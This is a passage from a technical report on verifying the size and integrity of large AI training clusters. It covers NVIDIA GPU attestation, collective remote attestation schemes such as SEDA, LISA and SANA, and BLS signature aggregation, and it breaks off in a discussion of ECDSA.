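The first confidential mode on Hopper treated NVLink as untrusted. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, a GPU had to encrypt data with its copy engine before sending it to another GPU, which could slow some workloads. Protected PCIe removed this delay by trusting NVLink and sending the data unencrypted. It requires all the GPUs in a server to be assigned to one confidential virtual machine, so that no other tenant shares the switches.

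An attacker with physical access could therefore read the traffic. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms this and calls the mode an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. It adds that the attacker would need an analyzer for a proprietary link and would probably have to modify the circuit board. These requirements are unlikely to stop an operator who owns the server.

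| Generation | NVLink traffic between GPUs | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Plain text | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

The Blackwell row is based on Nertney and Mandakolathur, who describe a mode that encrypts NVLink and assigns up to eight GPUs to one virtual machine. A 72-GPU Blackwell rack far exceeds that limit. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one security domain that covers the whole rack, including the interconnects. VentureBeat calls Vera Rubin the first platform to extend confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink at rack scale.

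Encryption helps with attestation because a device without the right keys can't read the traffic or insert its own. On Hopper, the topology check shows how the server was connected when the devices signed, and no cryptography protects the links afterwards.

NVIDIA's verifier also checks that the GPUs in a group are in the same mode. Newer reports contain a flag for single-GPU, multi-GPU or Protected PCIe mode, and verification fails if one GPU is in multi-GPU mode and another in single-GPU mode. This check detects a badly configured group, but it doesn't detect a GPU whose report is missing.

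### What encryption costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compared the same eight-GPU B200 server with confidential computing on and off. The company Confidential.ai published the results in June 2026.

| What the test measured | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Inference on 4 GPUs | About 1.5 percent of throughput |
| Inference on 8 GPUs | About 3 percent of throughput |
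| Training on 8 GPUs | 10 to 13 percent |
| Copying data between GPUs | 11 to 18 percent of bandwidth |
| A small write from one GPU to another | 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 |

The inference figures apply to well-configured software and fairly long answers. With unsuitable settings the loss reached 30 to 40 percent, and even a well-configured server lost about 14 percent when the answers were short.

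Training loses more performance because the GPUs constantly combine their results, and the paper attributes the whole loss to encrypting that traffic. It reports a bandwidth loss of about 10 percent for these collective operations, but its own measurements imply losses of 16 percent in one test (from 185 to 156 GB/s) and 13 percent in another (from 149 to 130 GB/s).

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of the performance of an unprotected system. That figure fits the inference results but would mislead someone planning a training run. If Rubin GPUs slowed down as much as the B200s did, the operator of the example cluster would lose the equivalent of 26 to 33 of its 256 racks during training. An operator with no confidential data to protect would have good reason to object if a regulator required this mode just to count chips.

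These overheads come from encrypting traffic, and signing an occasional report should add very little by comparison. The paper didn't measure attestation or traffic between servers. Nertney and Gilson say that NVIDIA is also extending attestation to "out-of-band" methods, which use a separate management connection instead of the machine's main software. NVIDIA's switch trays already work this way.

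### Attesting a switch tray

The switch tray in a GB200 rack, from the Blackwell generation, is a small computer in its own right. Besides two NVLink switch chips it has a CPU, an operating system and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate processor for remote administration. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes what each part can attest:

| Component | What its signed measurements cover |
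|---|---|
| BMC | The BMC's firmware |
| FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) | The FPGA's configuration |
| CPU | The CPU's boot firmware |
| Two NVLink switch chips | Each chip's firmware |
| TPM (a security chip connected to the CPU) | The operating system's bootloaders and some boot settings |

Each switch chip has a separate security chip, called an external root of trust, that signs for it. The security chip holds a private key and measures the memory where the switch's firmware is stored. The BMC, FPGA and CPU firmware have the same arrangement.

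The BMC acts as the aggregator for everything except the TPM. A verifier would use it as follows:

1. Log in to the BMC through its dedicated Ethernet port and ask for the list of components.
2. Download the certificate chain of each component.
3. Send the BMC a nonce for each component and request all its measurements.
4. Wait while the BMC passes on the request over the tray's internal connections.
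5. Download the signed measurements and check them against the certificate and NVIDIA's reference values.

The verifier never communicates with the components directly. A compromised BMC could withhold a report, but it couldn't forge one without the component's key. NVIDIA's alternative command-line interface makes the nonce optional and lets the BMC generate one if it is missing, so an outside verifier has to supply its own.

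The TPM's evidence takes another route, through the switch's operating system and a separate management network. NVIDIA installs the TPM's attestation key before delivery. According to NVIDIA's documentation on reference measurements, attestation covers the core boot firmware, drivers and security configuration.

None of these measurements covers cabling. If an operator moved a switch tray from one rack to another, its firmware and boot settings would stay the same, so it would pass in either rack. NVIDIA leaves serial numbers and other details of individual devices out of its reference values, which makes sense for finding outdated or altered firmware. The certificates distinguish one device from another, so a verifier who kept a record of them could recognize the tray, but still wouldn't know which GPUs it connected.

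Attestation now covers more of the rack. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* adds the NVLink 6 switch chip, used in Vera Rubin, and the ConnectX-9 network card. Switches on the scale-out network raise separate questions about what they can prove about their neighbors.

### Binding separate components together

A verifier could collect valid reports from all 144 GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switch chips of a Vera Rubin rack and still not know whether the devices are in the same rack. This is the binding problem that Nertney and Gilson raised, which allows relay and substitution attacks.

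A nonce doesn't help against either attack, because it shows only that the signature is recent. The verifier needs evidence that ties each report to the other components, and current products supply this for some connections.

A shared key links the CPU and GPU. When the confidential virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU's firmware agree on this key and use it to encrypt their messages. According to Intel's documentation, the CPU's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that passes between them, which is why Intel considers checking both more secure than checking the GPU alone. A verifier who trusts the software in the virtual machine can trust that it set up the connection with the same GPU it attested.

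Hopper provides lists of PDIs for the links between GPUs and switches, and NVIDIA could extend this approach to a rack. If every Rubin GPU listed all 36 switch chips and every switch chip listed all 72 GPUs, the verifier would have to compare 2,592 connections, each reported from both ends, which a computer can do easily. It would be harder to ensure that each device gets its neighbors' identifiers over the physical link, so that the operator's software can't supply them.

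The components of a GB200 switch tray have the weakest binding. Each signs its own measurements, and the documented format has no field that ties one component's signature to another's. They share a tray and a BMC, but an outside verifier has to trust the BMC's list of components.

Nertney and Gilson also mention inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy, the rules for which evidence is acceptable. Both problems make binding harder when a server's CPU and GPUs come from different companies. Vera Rubin avoids some of this because NVIDIA designs the CPU, GPU, switch and network card, but the verifier then depends even more on NVIDIA.

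### Support from other companies

Google Cloud's attestation service accepts NVIDIA evidence for a single GPU, for Protected PCIe and for multi-GPU mode. Google Cloud's documentation defines Protected PCIe as NVIDIA does, as eight Hopper GPUs with four switches. NVIDIA's confidential modes on Hopper and Blackwell need a CPU that can isolate virtual machines, and both AMD and Intel make suitable ones.

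Another company's attestation service may still rely on the GPU maker's verification. When a customer asks Intel's service to check only a GPU, Intel forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and copies the answer into its own signed result. Intel can use a local verifier instead, but that also comes from NVIDIA.

Census Labs evaluated confidential GPUs in cloud setups and found that the core attestation process worked as expected. It also found that the process depends on firmware that outsiders can't independently verify, and that the way devices sign their reports concentrates trust in the vendors. Two governments checking on each other would probably want to inspect the firmware themselves.

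### What a tenant learns and what a regulator learns

A tenant who runs the Protected PCIe check learns that the server has eight genuine GPUs and four genuine switches, all with approved firmware and connected correctly. This is strong evidence against a dishonest administrator or malicious software on the host. The tenant chose the machine, runs the tool and loses its own data if the result is wrong, so it has a strong incentive to run the check properly.

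A company that trains models in its own data center is both tenant and operator, so it has little reason to distrust the operator. But a regulator that wants to check the company can't simply trust the result, because the company runs the tool. The regulator would need the signed evidence for every server, made with a nonce the regulator supplied. It would also need the company to turn on confidential computing, because a server in ordinary mode fails the pre-checks even if all its GPUs are genuine.

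Confidential mode also removes two sources of information that a regulator might use to measure a training run. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. It also restricts what the BMC can read from the GPU to anonymous data about the card's health.

Each check also covers too little of the cluster for a regulator's purpose. If the example cluster's 18,432 accelerators were in eight-GPU Hopper servers, the regulator would receive 2,304 separate results. Even a perfect check of each Vera Rubin rack would produce 256 results. None of those results would show that the racks were in the same building or on the same scale-out network.

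A verifier can detect a missing GPU in a Hopper server because NVIDIA set the number of devices and the switches can list what connects to them. A rack also has a fixed design, so NVIDIA could plausibly build the same check for 72 GPUs. But an operator decides how many racks to put in a building, so the verifier has no fixed number to check against.

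## Collecting evidence from thousands of devices through a tree

Checking each rack of the example cluster separately would leave the verifier with 256 results and no way to join them. Since 2015, researchers have worked on a similar problem in networks of small devices, such as factory sensors and drones. Most use a spanning tree, in which every device except the one at the top has exactly one parent. The verifier's request travels down the tree, and each device then checks its children and sends a summary to its parent.

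### Why researchers turned to trees

A verifier that queries devices one at a time takes longer as the network grows, while one that queries them all at once has to keep track of every outstanding response. In a wireless network, many devices can't reach the verifier directly, so their neighbors have to relay every message.

The time needed to collect evidence depends heavily on the network's shape. Suppose each hop takes 20 milliseconds. In a chain of a million devices, a round trip to the far end would take about 11 hours. If each device has 12 children instead, a million devices fit within six hops of the top, and the round trip takes about a quarter of a second.

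### How SEDA works

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, proposed what they believed to be the first scheme for attesting a large network of devices as a whole. The network's owner prepares every device once:

1. The owner installs approved software on the device, along with a signing key, a certificate for that key and a certificate that states the software's correct hash.
2. When the device joins the network, it exchanges certificates with each neighbor. The two store each other's expected hash and agree on a secret key that only they share.

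A round then works like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to any device it likes, which becomes the root of the tree. The root picks a session number for the round and sends it to its neighbors.
2. A device that receives the session number for the first time accepts the sender as its parent and passes the request on to its other neighbors. If it has seen the number before, it tells the sender, which leaves it out of the count. This builds the tree and prevents double counting.
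3. Each device waits for its children and adds up their answers. It sends its parent two totals, τ for the devices below it that took part and β for those that passed.
4. The device protects the totals with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that requires the shared key. It computes a second MAC over the hash of its own software. The parent computes the same tag from the expected hash, and the device passes if the two match.
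5. The root signs the final totals, the verifier's nonce and the hash of its own software.

For a device j with children l, the totals are:

β_j = Σ (b_l + β_l) and τ_j = Σ (1 + τ_l)

Here b_l is 1 if child l passed and 0 if it failed. The totals leave out the root, so in a network of s devices the verifier accepts only if the root's signature is valid and β = τ = s − 1.

A network of seven devices might have a root with two children, each with two children of its own. If one device at the bottom runs altered software, its parent reports τ = 2 and β = 1, while the root's other child reports τ = 2 and β = 2. The root adds its own two children to these counts and gets τ = 6 and β = 5, so the verifier rejects the network.

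If the same device stays silent instead, SEDA leaves it out of both totals, so both are 5. The verifier notices the problem only because it already knows that the network has seven devices. A verifier of a GPU cluster often can't rely on a known device count, because that count may be what the operator has to prove.

### What SEDA assumes and how fast it is

SEDA assumes that the owner is honest and that attackers can change a device's software but not tamper with its hardware. Every device must be reachable, and the network's layout must not change during a round. The scheme does not address attacks that only block messages, and it treats a device that doesn't respond as compromised.

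The scheme also relies on a small protected area in each device. Malware can take over the rest of the device, but it can't change the attestation code or read the keys, so a parent can trust the totals its children send.

Asokan and colleagues based their estimates on two research designs for cheap processors, SMART at 8 MHz and TrustLite at 24 MHz. Computing a MAC takes 48 milliseconds on SMART and 0.3 milliseconds on TrustLite. Signing takes 57 seconds on SMART and a third of a second on TrustLite, so it makes sense that only the root has to sign.

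Neither SMART nor TrustLite existed as a manufactured chip, and nobody built a network of them. Asokan and colleagues instead simulated networks of up to a million devices, with 20 milliseconds per hop and a delay in place of each cryptographic operation. *Collective Remote Attestation at the Internet of Things Scale*, a survey of 20 schemes by Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, puts SEDA's run time for a million devices at about 1.4 seconds, which matches the plots for TrustLite. The plots for SMART probably understate the total, because they stay below 25 seconds and the root's signature alone should take 57 seconds.

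Giving each device more children makes the tree flatter, but each parent then has more MACs to check. On SMART, two children per device were best for networks of 10 or 100 devices, and four were best for networks of 1,000 or 10,000.

SEDA can also check a random sample of devices. For networks of more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9 percent gives a result accurate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. Smaller networks need a larger share. By the same standard formula, the example cluster would need a sample of about 6,300 accelerators, or a third of the total, and the one-point margin of error would equal 184 accelerators. That might be good enough for finding a widespread infection, but it's a poor way to check an exact count.

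### How much detail to send up the tree

In SEDA's basic version, the verifier learns only how many devices passed. *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes several levels of detail. The sizes below are for the example cluster, exclude signatures, and assume 4 bytes for each device's number and 8 bytes for each total, as in SEDA.

| Result | What the verifier learns | Size |
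|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether every device passed | 1 bit |
| Count | How many took part and how many passed | 16 bytes |
| List | Which devices passed | 74 KB |
| List with parents | Also where each device sits in the tree | 147 KB |

Carpent and colleagues also designed two schemes, both called LISA. In LISA-α, each device checks that the request is genuine, passes it on, measures its own software and sends a report to its parent, which only relays it upward. The verifier checks every report itself and lists which devices passed, which failed and which didn't reply.

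In LISA-s, each device waits for its children's reports, checks them and merges them into one list, which it sends to its parent with its own report. The verifier receives far fewer messages, but it has to trust the devices in between to have checked the reports.

The two schemes ran on an emulated wireless network of 5 to 40 devices, with delays based on a Raspberry Pi 2. With 40 devices, each device in LISA-α sent about three times as many bytes as in LISA-s. LISA-s took twice as long as LISA-α when each device had 1 MB of memory to measure, and eight times as long with 100 MB. LISA-s is slower because each device measures its own memory only after its children have reported, so each level of the tree has to wait for the one below. The devices did about the same amount of computing in both schemes.

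A lost connection also does more damage in LISA-s. The verifier loses the results for a device and every device below it, whereas in LISA-α some of those reports may already have arrived.

Either scheme can include each device's parent in the result. In LISA-α this information is unreliable, because a device doesn't check who sent it the request. Carpent and colleagues suggest an extra MAC to fix this. Even then, the verifier would learn only which connections the request used. In a GPU cluster, requests would probably travel over a management network, so the verifier would learn which server an accelerator answered through, but not its NVLink connections.

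### Design choices in later schemes

Later schemes differ mainly in what triggers a check, who judges the result and which keys the devices use. In most of the 20 schemes in the survey, the verifier requests a check, but in some, a protected clock on the device triggers the measurement of its software. A device can send its measurement elsewhere for comparison, or compare it with a stored list of permitted values and report only whether it matches. NVIDIA's GPUs send measurements, so a verifier can do the comparison independently.

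Choosing keys is mostly a compromise between speed and safety. In their basic form, both LISA schemes use one secret key for the whole network. This is enough against malware, which can't read the key, but an attacker who opened a single device could impersonate all the others. Ambrosin and colleagues call sharing one key potentially unsafe. They also found no scheme that distributed keys without a central authority, which is usually the network's owner.

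Run times for these schemes are only roughly comparable, because the researchers simulated very different conditions. SALAD, a scheme for networks with unreliable connections, took 10 to 20 minutes for 3,000 devices. Some other schemes replace the central verifier with regular "heartbeat" messages or a vote among neighboring devices, which helps mainly when devices fail or go missing.

### What can go wrong

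Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, compared 40 protocols and the attacks that each should withstand. These are some of the main problems:

| Problem | Usual countermeasure |
|---|---|
| An attacker records a healthy report and sends it again later | A nonce, counter or timestamp in each report |
| An attacker drops or delays reports | A deadline, after which a silent device counts as unhealthy |
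| Malware manipulates the clock to prepare healthy reports in advance | A clock that software can't change |
| Malware moves between devices during a round | Measuring all the devices at the same moment |
| An attacker extracts a key that every device shares | A different key for each device |

The fourth problem is the hardest to solve. Every device can pass its own check even if the devices were never all healthy at the same time. Almost all the protocols, including SEDA, have this weakness because measuring devices simultaneously requires well-synchronized clocks or special hardware.

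Ahmadi and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong correctness. A protocol is weakly correct if every device it reports as healthy really was healthy, which protects a regulator from deception. It is strongly correct if every device it reports as unhealthy was also unhealthy, which adds protection for an operator against false accusations. A treaty would probably need both protections.

The protocol SIMPLE+ has been tested with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within a given model. SIMPLE+ met the weak standard but failed the strong one. It counts a silent device as unhealthy, so an attacker can make a healthy device fail by blocking its message. The model covered only two devices and at most two rounds, so the results are limited evidence about large networks. Most of the other protocols have weaker support, usually only proof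 sketches or informal arguments from their designers.

As far as Ahmadi and colleagues know, none of the 40 protocols gives the verifier both a list of devices and the connections between them. An operator who has to prove a link map therefore can't apply an existing scheme from this field to GPUs.

### Recent work on timing and untrusted helpers

Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, tried to shorten the gap between the first and last measurement in a round. "TOCTOU" stands for "time of check to time of use". During the gap, device A can pass its check and then become infected before device B is measured. The verifier then receives two good reports and wrongly concludes that both devices are healthy.

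TRAIN makes devices start attestation at nearly the same time, using either their clocks or their depth in the tree. It also avoids measuring all of a device's memory in every round, which is slow on small processors. A common 8 MHz chip takes about 450 milliseconds to measure 4 KB. In one version, protected hardware instead records when the program last changed, and the device reports that time. TRAIN also gives attestation messages priority at the network interface, so malware on a device can't block them. Like most earlier schemes, it assumes an honest verifier and no physical attacks.

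A verifier of a GPU cluster can limit the gap between the accelerators' signatures without trusting the operator's clocks. If it sends the same new nonce to every accelerator and times how long the last report takes to arrive, it knows that the accelerators signed all the reports within that time. It doesn't know that they were all in the right state at the same instant, but a window of a few seconds would leave the operator little time to change anything.

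Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, dropped the assumption that the owner can fully trust the verifier. Their verifier is a cloud service that collects and checks the evidence for the owner. They assume it is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the rules but may try to learn the owner's secrets and use them to gain access to the devices.

Each device in ESAU has a security chip that measures its software and computes a MAC. Parents combine their children's MACs with XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit, so the combined MAC is as short as a single one. This saves bandwidth but little work for the cloud service, because it still has to recompute every device's MAC. If the combined MAC is wrong, the service can't easily identify which device caused the problem.

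MACs have a more basic drawback for a regulator, because anyone who can check a MAC can also create one. An inspector who held the keys could forge the evidence, so a failed check would not convince a third party that the operator had cheated. Signatures avoid this problem because checking them requires only a public key. SANA, a scheme from 2016, uses signatures that even untrusted aggregators can combine.

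### A tree for the example cluster

A data center is already organized as a tree. Each server collects reports from its four accelerators, each rack collects from its 18 servers, and a building-wide aggregator collects from 256 racks and passes the result to the verifier.

| Step | Reports per round | Reports arriving at one aggregator or verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to server | 18,432 | 4 |
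| Server to rack | 4,608 | 18 |
| Rack to building | 256 | 256 |
| Building to verifier | 1 | 1 |

Each accelerator is three hops from the building's aggregator and four from the verifier. The round involves 23,297 requests and as many reports. If the accelerators themselves formed a binary tree, the deepest would be 14 hops from the top.

The building's aggregator handles most of the load, receiving 256 reports. If the operator divided the racks into 16 groups of 16, the tree would have one more hop and 16 more reports, but no aggregator would receive more than 18. Including the CPUs, network cards and NVLink switch chips would triple the number of attesting devices to 55,296 without making the tree deeper.

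With SEDA's method, a healthy rack would report totals of 72 and 72, and the building would report 18,432 and 18,432. If one accelerator had the wrong firmware, the building's second total would be 18,431. The verifier would detect the fault but need a list to locate it. Carpent and colleagues suggest starting with a brief result and asking for more detail only if it shows a failure.

This saves traffic, which is important for battery-powered sensors but hardly matters in a data center. If an accelerator's report and certificates take up 10 KB, all 18,432 reports would come to 184 MB, which a single Rubin GPU's scale-out connection could carry in about a millisecond. At 20 kilobits per second, the lowest speed of the ZigBee radio standard, the same data would take more than 20 hours.

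Each GPU can also sign with its own attestation key, so the cluster needs neither a shared key nor neighbors that vouch for each other. The two main reasons for sending only a summary, slow links and slow signatures, are therefore weak for a GPU cluster. LISA-α seems the better model, with the tree delivering complete reports instead of replacing them with summaries.

### When the owner is under suspicion

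The larger difference is that a GPU operator under inspection may gain from a wrong result, and so might cheat. The schemes for small devices help an owner find infected devices, and that owner loses if the result is wrong.

| Part of the scheme | Network of small devices | GPU cluster under inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificates | The owner issues them | The manufacturer issues them |
| Approved software | The owner decides | The verifier has to decide or agree |
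| Number of devices | The owner knows it and has no reason to lie | The operator may have to prove it |
| Aggregators | Devices with protected code | Servers that the operator controls |
| Physical attacks | Most schemes exclude them | The operator has the chips all the time |

With SEDA's setup, a dishonest owner could certify any software as correct and create certificates for devices that don't exist. Certificates from the manufacturer prevent the owner from inventing devices, as long as the manufacturer is trustworthy. To catch improperly certified software, the verifier needs its own list of permitted firmware.

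Aggregators are a harder problem. SEDA's totals are reliable only because protected code in each device computes them. If an ordinary server under the operator's control adds up the results, the verifier has to trust the operator for the total. Asokan and colleagues describe a variant for physical attacks in which a device's parent and grandparent both check its report. It works unless two neighboring devices are compromised, which an operator who controls every server could easily arrange.

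The most useful safeguard is to keep every accelerator's signature and have the verifier check it. An aggregator can then withhold a report but not forge one, as with the management controller in NVIDIA's switch trays. Because the reports identify individual devices, the verifier can also compare two clusters' lists and find any accelerator that appears in both. With SEDA's totals alone, it couldn't tell whether two clusters of 9,216 devices overlapped.

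If the verifier wants the servers to summarize the devices' evidence, it could require evidence about the summarizing software too. An aggregator could run in a confidential virtual machine. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains, attestation covers the software loaded when such a machine starts, so the verifier could confirm that the aggregator loaded the agreed program. The operator could still disconnect the aggregator, and confidential computing does not protect against every physical attack.

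ESAU comes closest to these conditions because it limits trust in the party that collects the evidence. But the owner of the devices still sets them up in a secure place and is the one who benefits from an honest result. None of these recent schemes assumes that the owner is the adversary.

The verifier also can't learn from the tree how many racks to expect. If the operator leaves a whole rack out of the tree, no request reaches that rack, but the totals are still consistent and the signatures are still valid.

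## Combining thousands of signatures into one

In the example cluster, the tree delivers 18,432 signatures to the verifier, one from each accelerator. Some signature schemes let an aggregator merge them into one signature of ordinary length without knowing any private key. The result is a multi-signature if all the devices signed the same message, and an aggregate signature if they signed different ones. The verifier can check either kind against the devices' public keys, so, unlike with SEDA's totals, it doesn't have to trust the aggregator.

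### How BLS signatures add up

The best-known scheme of this kind is BLS, which Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham proposed in 2001. *Quantum Disruption* (2025) describes how the Ethereum blockchain uses BLS to combine the votes of thousands of validators, the computers that confirm new blocks, into one 96-byte signature.

BLS works with points on elliptic curves. Multiplying a public point P by a secret number x is easy, but no ordinary computer can recover x from the result in a reasonable time. Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in the draft internet standard *BLS Signatures*, define operations that amount to this:

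1. Device i picks a secret number x_i and publishes the public key PK_i = x_i · P.
2. To sign a message m, it hashes the message to a curve point H(m) and computes σ_i = x_i · H(m).
3. The aggregator adds the signatures: σ = σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_n.
4. The verifier adds the public keys and checks that e(σ, P) = e(H(m), PK_1 + PK_2 + … + PK_n).

The function e is a pairing. It takes two points and satisfies e(a·U, b·V) = e(U, V)^(ab), so a multiplier has the same effect whichever point it multiplies.

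Suppose three devices have the secret numbers 3, 5 and 7. Their signatures add up to 15 · H(m) and their public keys to 15 · P. Both sides of the check then equal e(H(m), P)^15, although nobody has put the three secrets together. If the third device hadn't signed, the left side would have the exponent 8 and the check would fail.

The aggregator can also add up signatures on different messages, but the verifier then needs a separate pairing for each message:

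e(σ, P) = e(H(m_1), PK_1) × e(H(m_2), PK_2) × … × e(H(m_n), PK_n)

Checking the combined signature of n devices takes n + 1 pairings, compared with 2n for checking their signatures separately. If several devices signed the same message, the verifier can add their public keys first and use one pairing for the whole group.

### Rogue keys

Adding up public keys creates a weakness. Someone who sees PK_1 before choosing a key can publish PK_2 = x_2 · P − PK_1. The two keys add up to x_2 · P, so the attacker, who knows x_2, can produce a signature that appears to come from both devices. An operator who could register such a key could claim that an accelerator had signed when it hadn't.

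The usual defense relies on the attacker not knowing the secret number behind the rogue key, x_2 − x_1. Each device must therefore supply a proof of possession, a signature on its own public key made with a different hash function. The verifier checks each key's proof once and can store the result. Boneh and colleagues warn that without this step, the fast check for a single message does not protect against forgery.

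The draft allows two other defenses. The verifier can reject any aggregate in which two messages are the same, or each device can put its public key in front of the message before signing. With either defense, all the messages in an accepted aggregate are different, so the verifier cannot use the fast check. *One For All* (2025), a paper on formally verifying protocols that use aggregate signatures, notes that proof of possession preserves the fast check.

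A GPU that generates its key in protected hardware can't choose a rogue key, so a manufacturer's certificate might be enough. A proof of possession still takes little extra work and protects against a mistake in certification. On a chip like the H100, whose attestation key depends on its firmware, the verifier would need a new proof after some firmware updates.

### SANA and its exceptions

Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2016), in *SANA*, combined both kinds of signature in a scheme for networks of small devices. They assumed that nearly all the devices would be healthy and could therefore sign the same default message. A round works like this:

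1. The verifier sends a nonce and a token, in which the network's owner has signed the list of approved software.
2. Each device measures its software. If the result is on the list, the device signs the default message M, which contains a hash of the whole list, the nonce and a counter. If not, it signs a message that contains its actual measurement, and attaches that message and its public key.
3. The aggregators add up the signatures and merge the attached exceptions.
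4. The verifier subtracts the exceptions' public keys from the sum of all the keys and checks the rest against M.

If K is the sum of all the keys and K_j is the sum for the devices that signed exception m_j, the check is:

e(σ, P) = e(H(M), K − K_1 − … − K_μ) × e(H(m_1), K_1) × … × e(H(m_μ), K_μ)

Ambrosin and colleagues call this an optimistic aggregate signature. Because M contains a hash of the whole list, devices with different approved software still sign the same message. A cluster's GPUs, CPUs and switch chips could share one signature, though the verifier wouldn't learn which approved version each was running.

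The signature takes 32 bytes, plus 32 for each device with unapproved software and 20 for each different measurement among those devices. If three accelerators in the example cluster had the same outdated firmware, the signature would be 148 bytes, and the verifier could identify all three. Verifying it would require three pairings, which took about 23 milliseconds on the small cloud server that Ambrosin and colleagues used.

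The aggregators hold none of the devices' keys, so they can lose or spoil signatures but not forge them. This is a big improvement over SEDA, where an attacker who opens one device can falsify the results for others. However, if one accelerator doesn't answer, SANA's protocol still includes its key in the sum, so the whole check fails. The underlying signature scheme lets the verifier subtract missing keys, but someone has to tell it which keys are missing.

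In simulation, SANA attested a million devices in 2.5 seconds. The simulated delays were based on measurements from a low-end research platform called TyTAN, where signing once takes 2.2 seconds, so signing accounts for most of the time. The 2.5 seconds probably applies to the simulation in which faster machines, such as Raspberry Pis and cloud servers, aggregated the signatures. If TyTAN devices did that too, in a tree with four children per device, the paper's formula would give at least 5.7 seconds.

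SANA's claim of constant verification time also leaves out adding up the public keys. At 0.33 milliseconds per key, this would take the cloud server six seconds for the example cluster and five and a half minutes for a million devices. The verifier has to repeat the addition only when the membership list changes.

SANA lets the owner compute this sum because its design assumes the owner is trustworthy. In an inspection, the verifier should compute it from the manufacturer-certified keys itself. An inspection would also need a different token system, because SANA's devices ignore requests without a token from the owner. This protects them from floods of false requests, but it would let an operator block an inspection by withholding tokens.

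### What the example cluster would save

The P-384 version of ECDSA, a common signature scheme, produces 96-byte signatures. If every accelerator in the example cluster used it, a round would produce about 1.8 MB of signatures. A combined BLS signature can be as short as 48 bytes. The verifier also needs a 2,304-byte bitmap, with one bit for each accelerator on the membership list, showing which keys to add. Together they take about 2.4 KB, or about 1/750 of the ECDSA total.

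Boneh and colleagues recommend 96-byte signatures for aggregation because public keys then take 48 bytes instead of 96. The total per round is still 2.4 KB, and the list of keys the verifier must store shrinks from 1.8 MB to 0.9 MB. The comparison with P-384 is slightly unfair because P-384 offers about 192 bits of security and the BLS curve about 126.

Signatures are also a small part of the evidence. At 10 KB per accelerator, the reports and certificates take up 184 MB in total, so merging the signatures alone would save about 1 percent. Having all the accelerators sign the same message would save far more, because the verifier would then need only one copy of it.

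Verification is also much faster when the messages are identical. According to Boneh and colleagues, a typical laptop takes 79 microseconds to check an ECDSA signature at the 128-bit security level and 2,700 microseconds to check a BLS signature. The BLS check needs two pairings, so the table assumes 1,350 microseconds per pairing. It excludes the time needed to add the public keys.

| What the verifier checks | Pairings | Approximate time |
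|---|---|---|
| 18,432 separate ECDSA signatures | None | 1.5 seconds |
| 18,432 separate BLS signatures | 36,864 | 50 seconds |
| One BLS aggregate, all messages different | 18,433 | 25 seconds |
| One BLS aggregate, one message per rack | 257 | 0.35 seconds |
| One BLS aggregate, one message for all | 2 | 2.7 milliseconds |

BLS is therefore slower than ECDSA unless many accelerators sign the same message. This is a problem for reports that contain connection information, like the switch identifiers in Hopper reports, because that information differs from server to server. One message per rack would be a sensible compromise. In each of the example cluster's Vera Rubin racks, all 72 GPUs connect to the same 36 switch chips, so the GPUs could all sign the same list of switches.

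A verifier with a good connection gains little from combining signatures. It can download 184 MB in 15 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. P-384 signatures take longer to check than the ones in the table, but even if they took ten times as long, a laptop would finish in 15 seconds.

Aggregation is more useful if the operator has to publish the results. Hourly rounds for a year would add 15.5 GB to a public log with P-384 signatures, but only 21 MB with BLS signatures and bitmaps. Each country that checked the log would save the same storage and computing time. Aggregation also helps if the only permitted connection out of a secure site is very slow. At 20 kilobits per second, one round of P-384 signatures would take 12 minutes to send, and the BLS version would take one second.

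Combining signatures can also protect some of the operator's secrets, because a shared message doesn't reveal each device's exact firmware, but the bitmap still shows which chips took part. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregate-Signatures* (Wei, Han and Liu, 2026) presents two BLS-based schemes with different trade-offs between privacy and protection against forgery.

A single bad signature makes the whole sum fail verification, and the verifier can't tell from the sum whose it was. The BLS draft's aggregation step doesn't check the signatures it combines. If the aggregator keeps the sums for smaller groups, the verifier can find the bad signature by repeatedly halving the group that fails. Finding one among 18,432 would take at most 15 further checks, or about 40 milliseconds.

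*Doubly Aggregatable Signatures* (Fuchsbauer, Garimidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that might help with evidence about neighbors. It adds a second group of signers, who attest to the signatures they have observed from the first. The final result includes a bitmap of who observed whom. If the GPUs were the first group and the 36 NVLink switch chips in each Vera Rubin rack were the second, the bitmap would need 36 bits per GPU, or about 83 KB for the example cluster. The bitmap wouldn't by itself prove a fast link, because a signature can reach a switch chip by another route.

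### Working with ECDSA

Current NVIDIA hardware can't use BLS aggregation directly. NVIDIA lists ECDSA P-384 as the signature algorithm for every attesting part of a GB200 switch tray. An ECDSA signature contains a number s = (h + r·x) / k, where h is the message's hash, x is the private key, k is a new random number and r is derived from k. Each signature has a different k, so a verifier can't check the sum of the signatures against the sum of the public keys.

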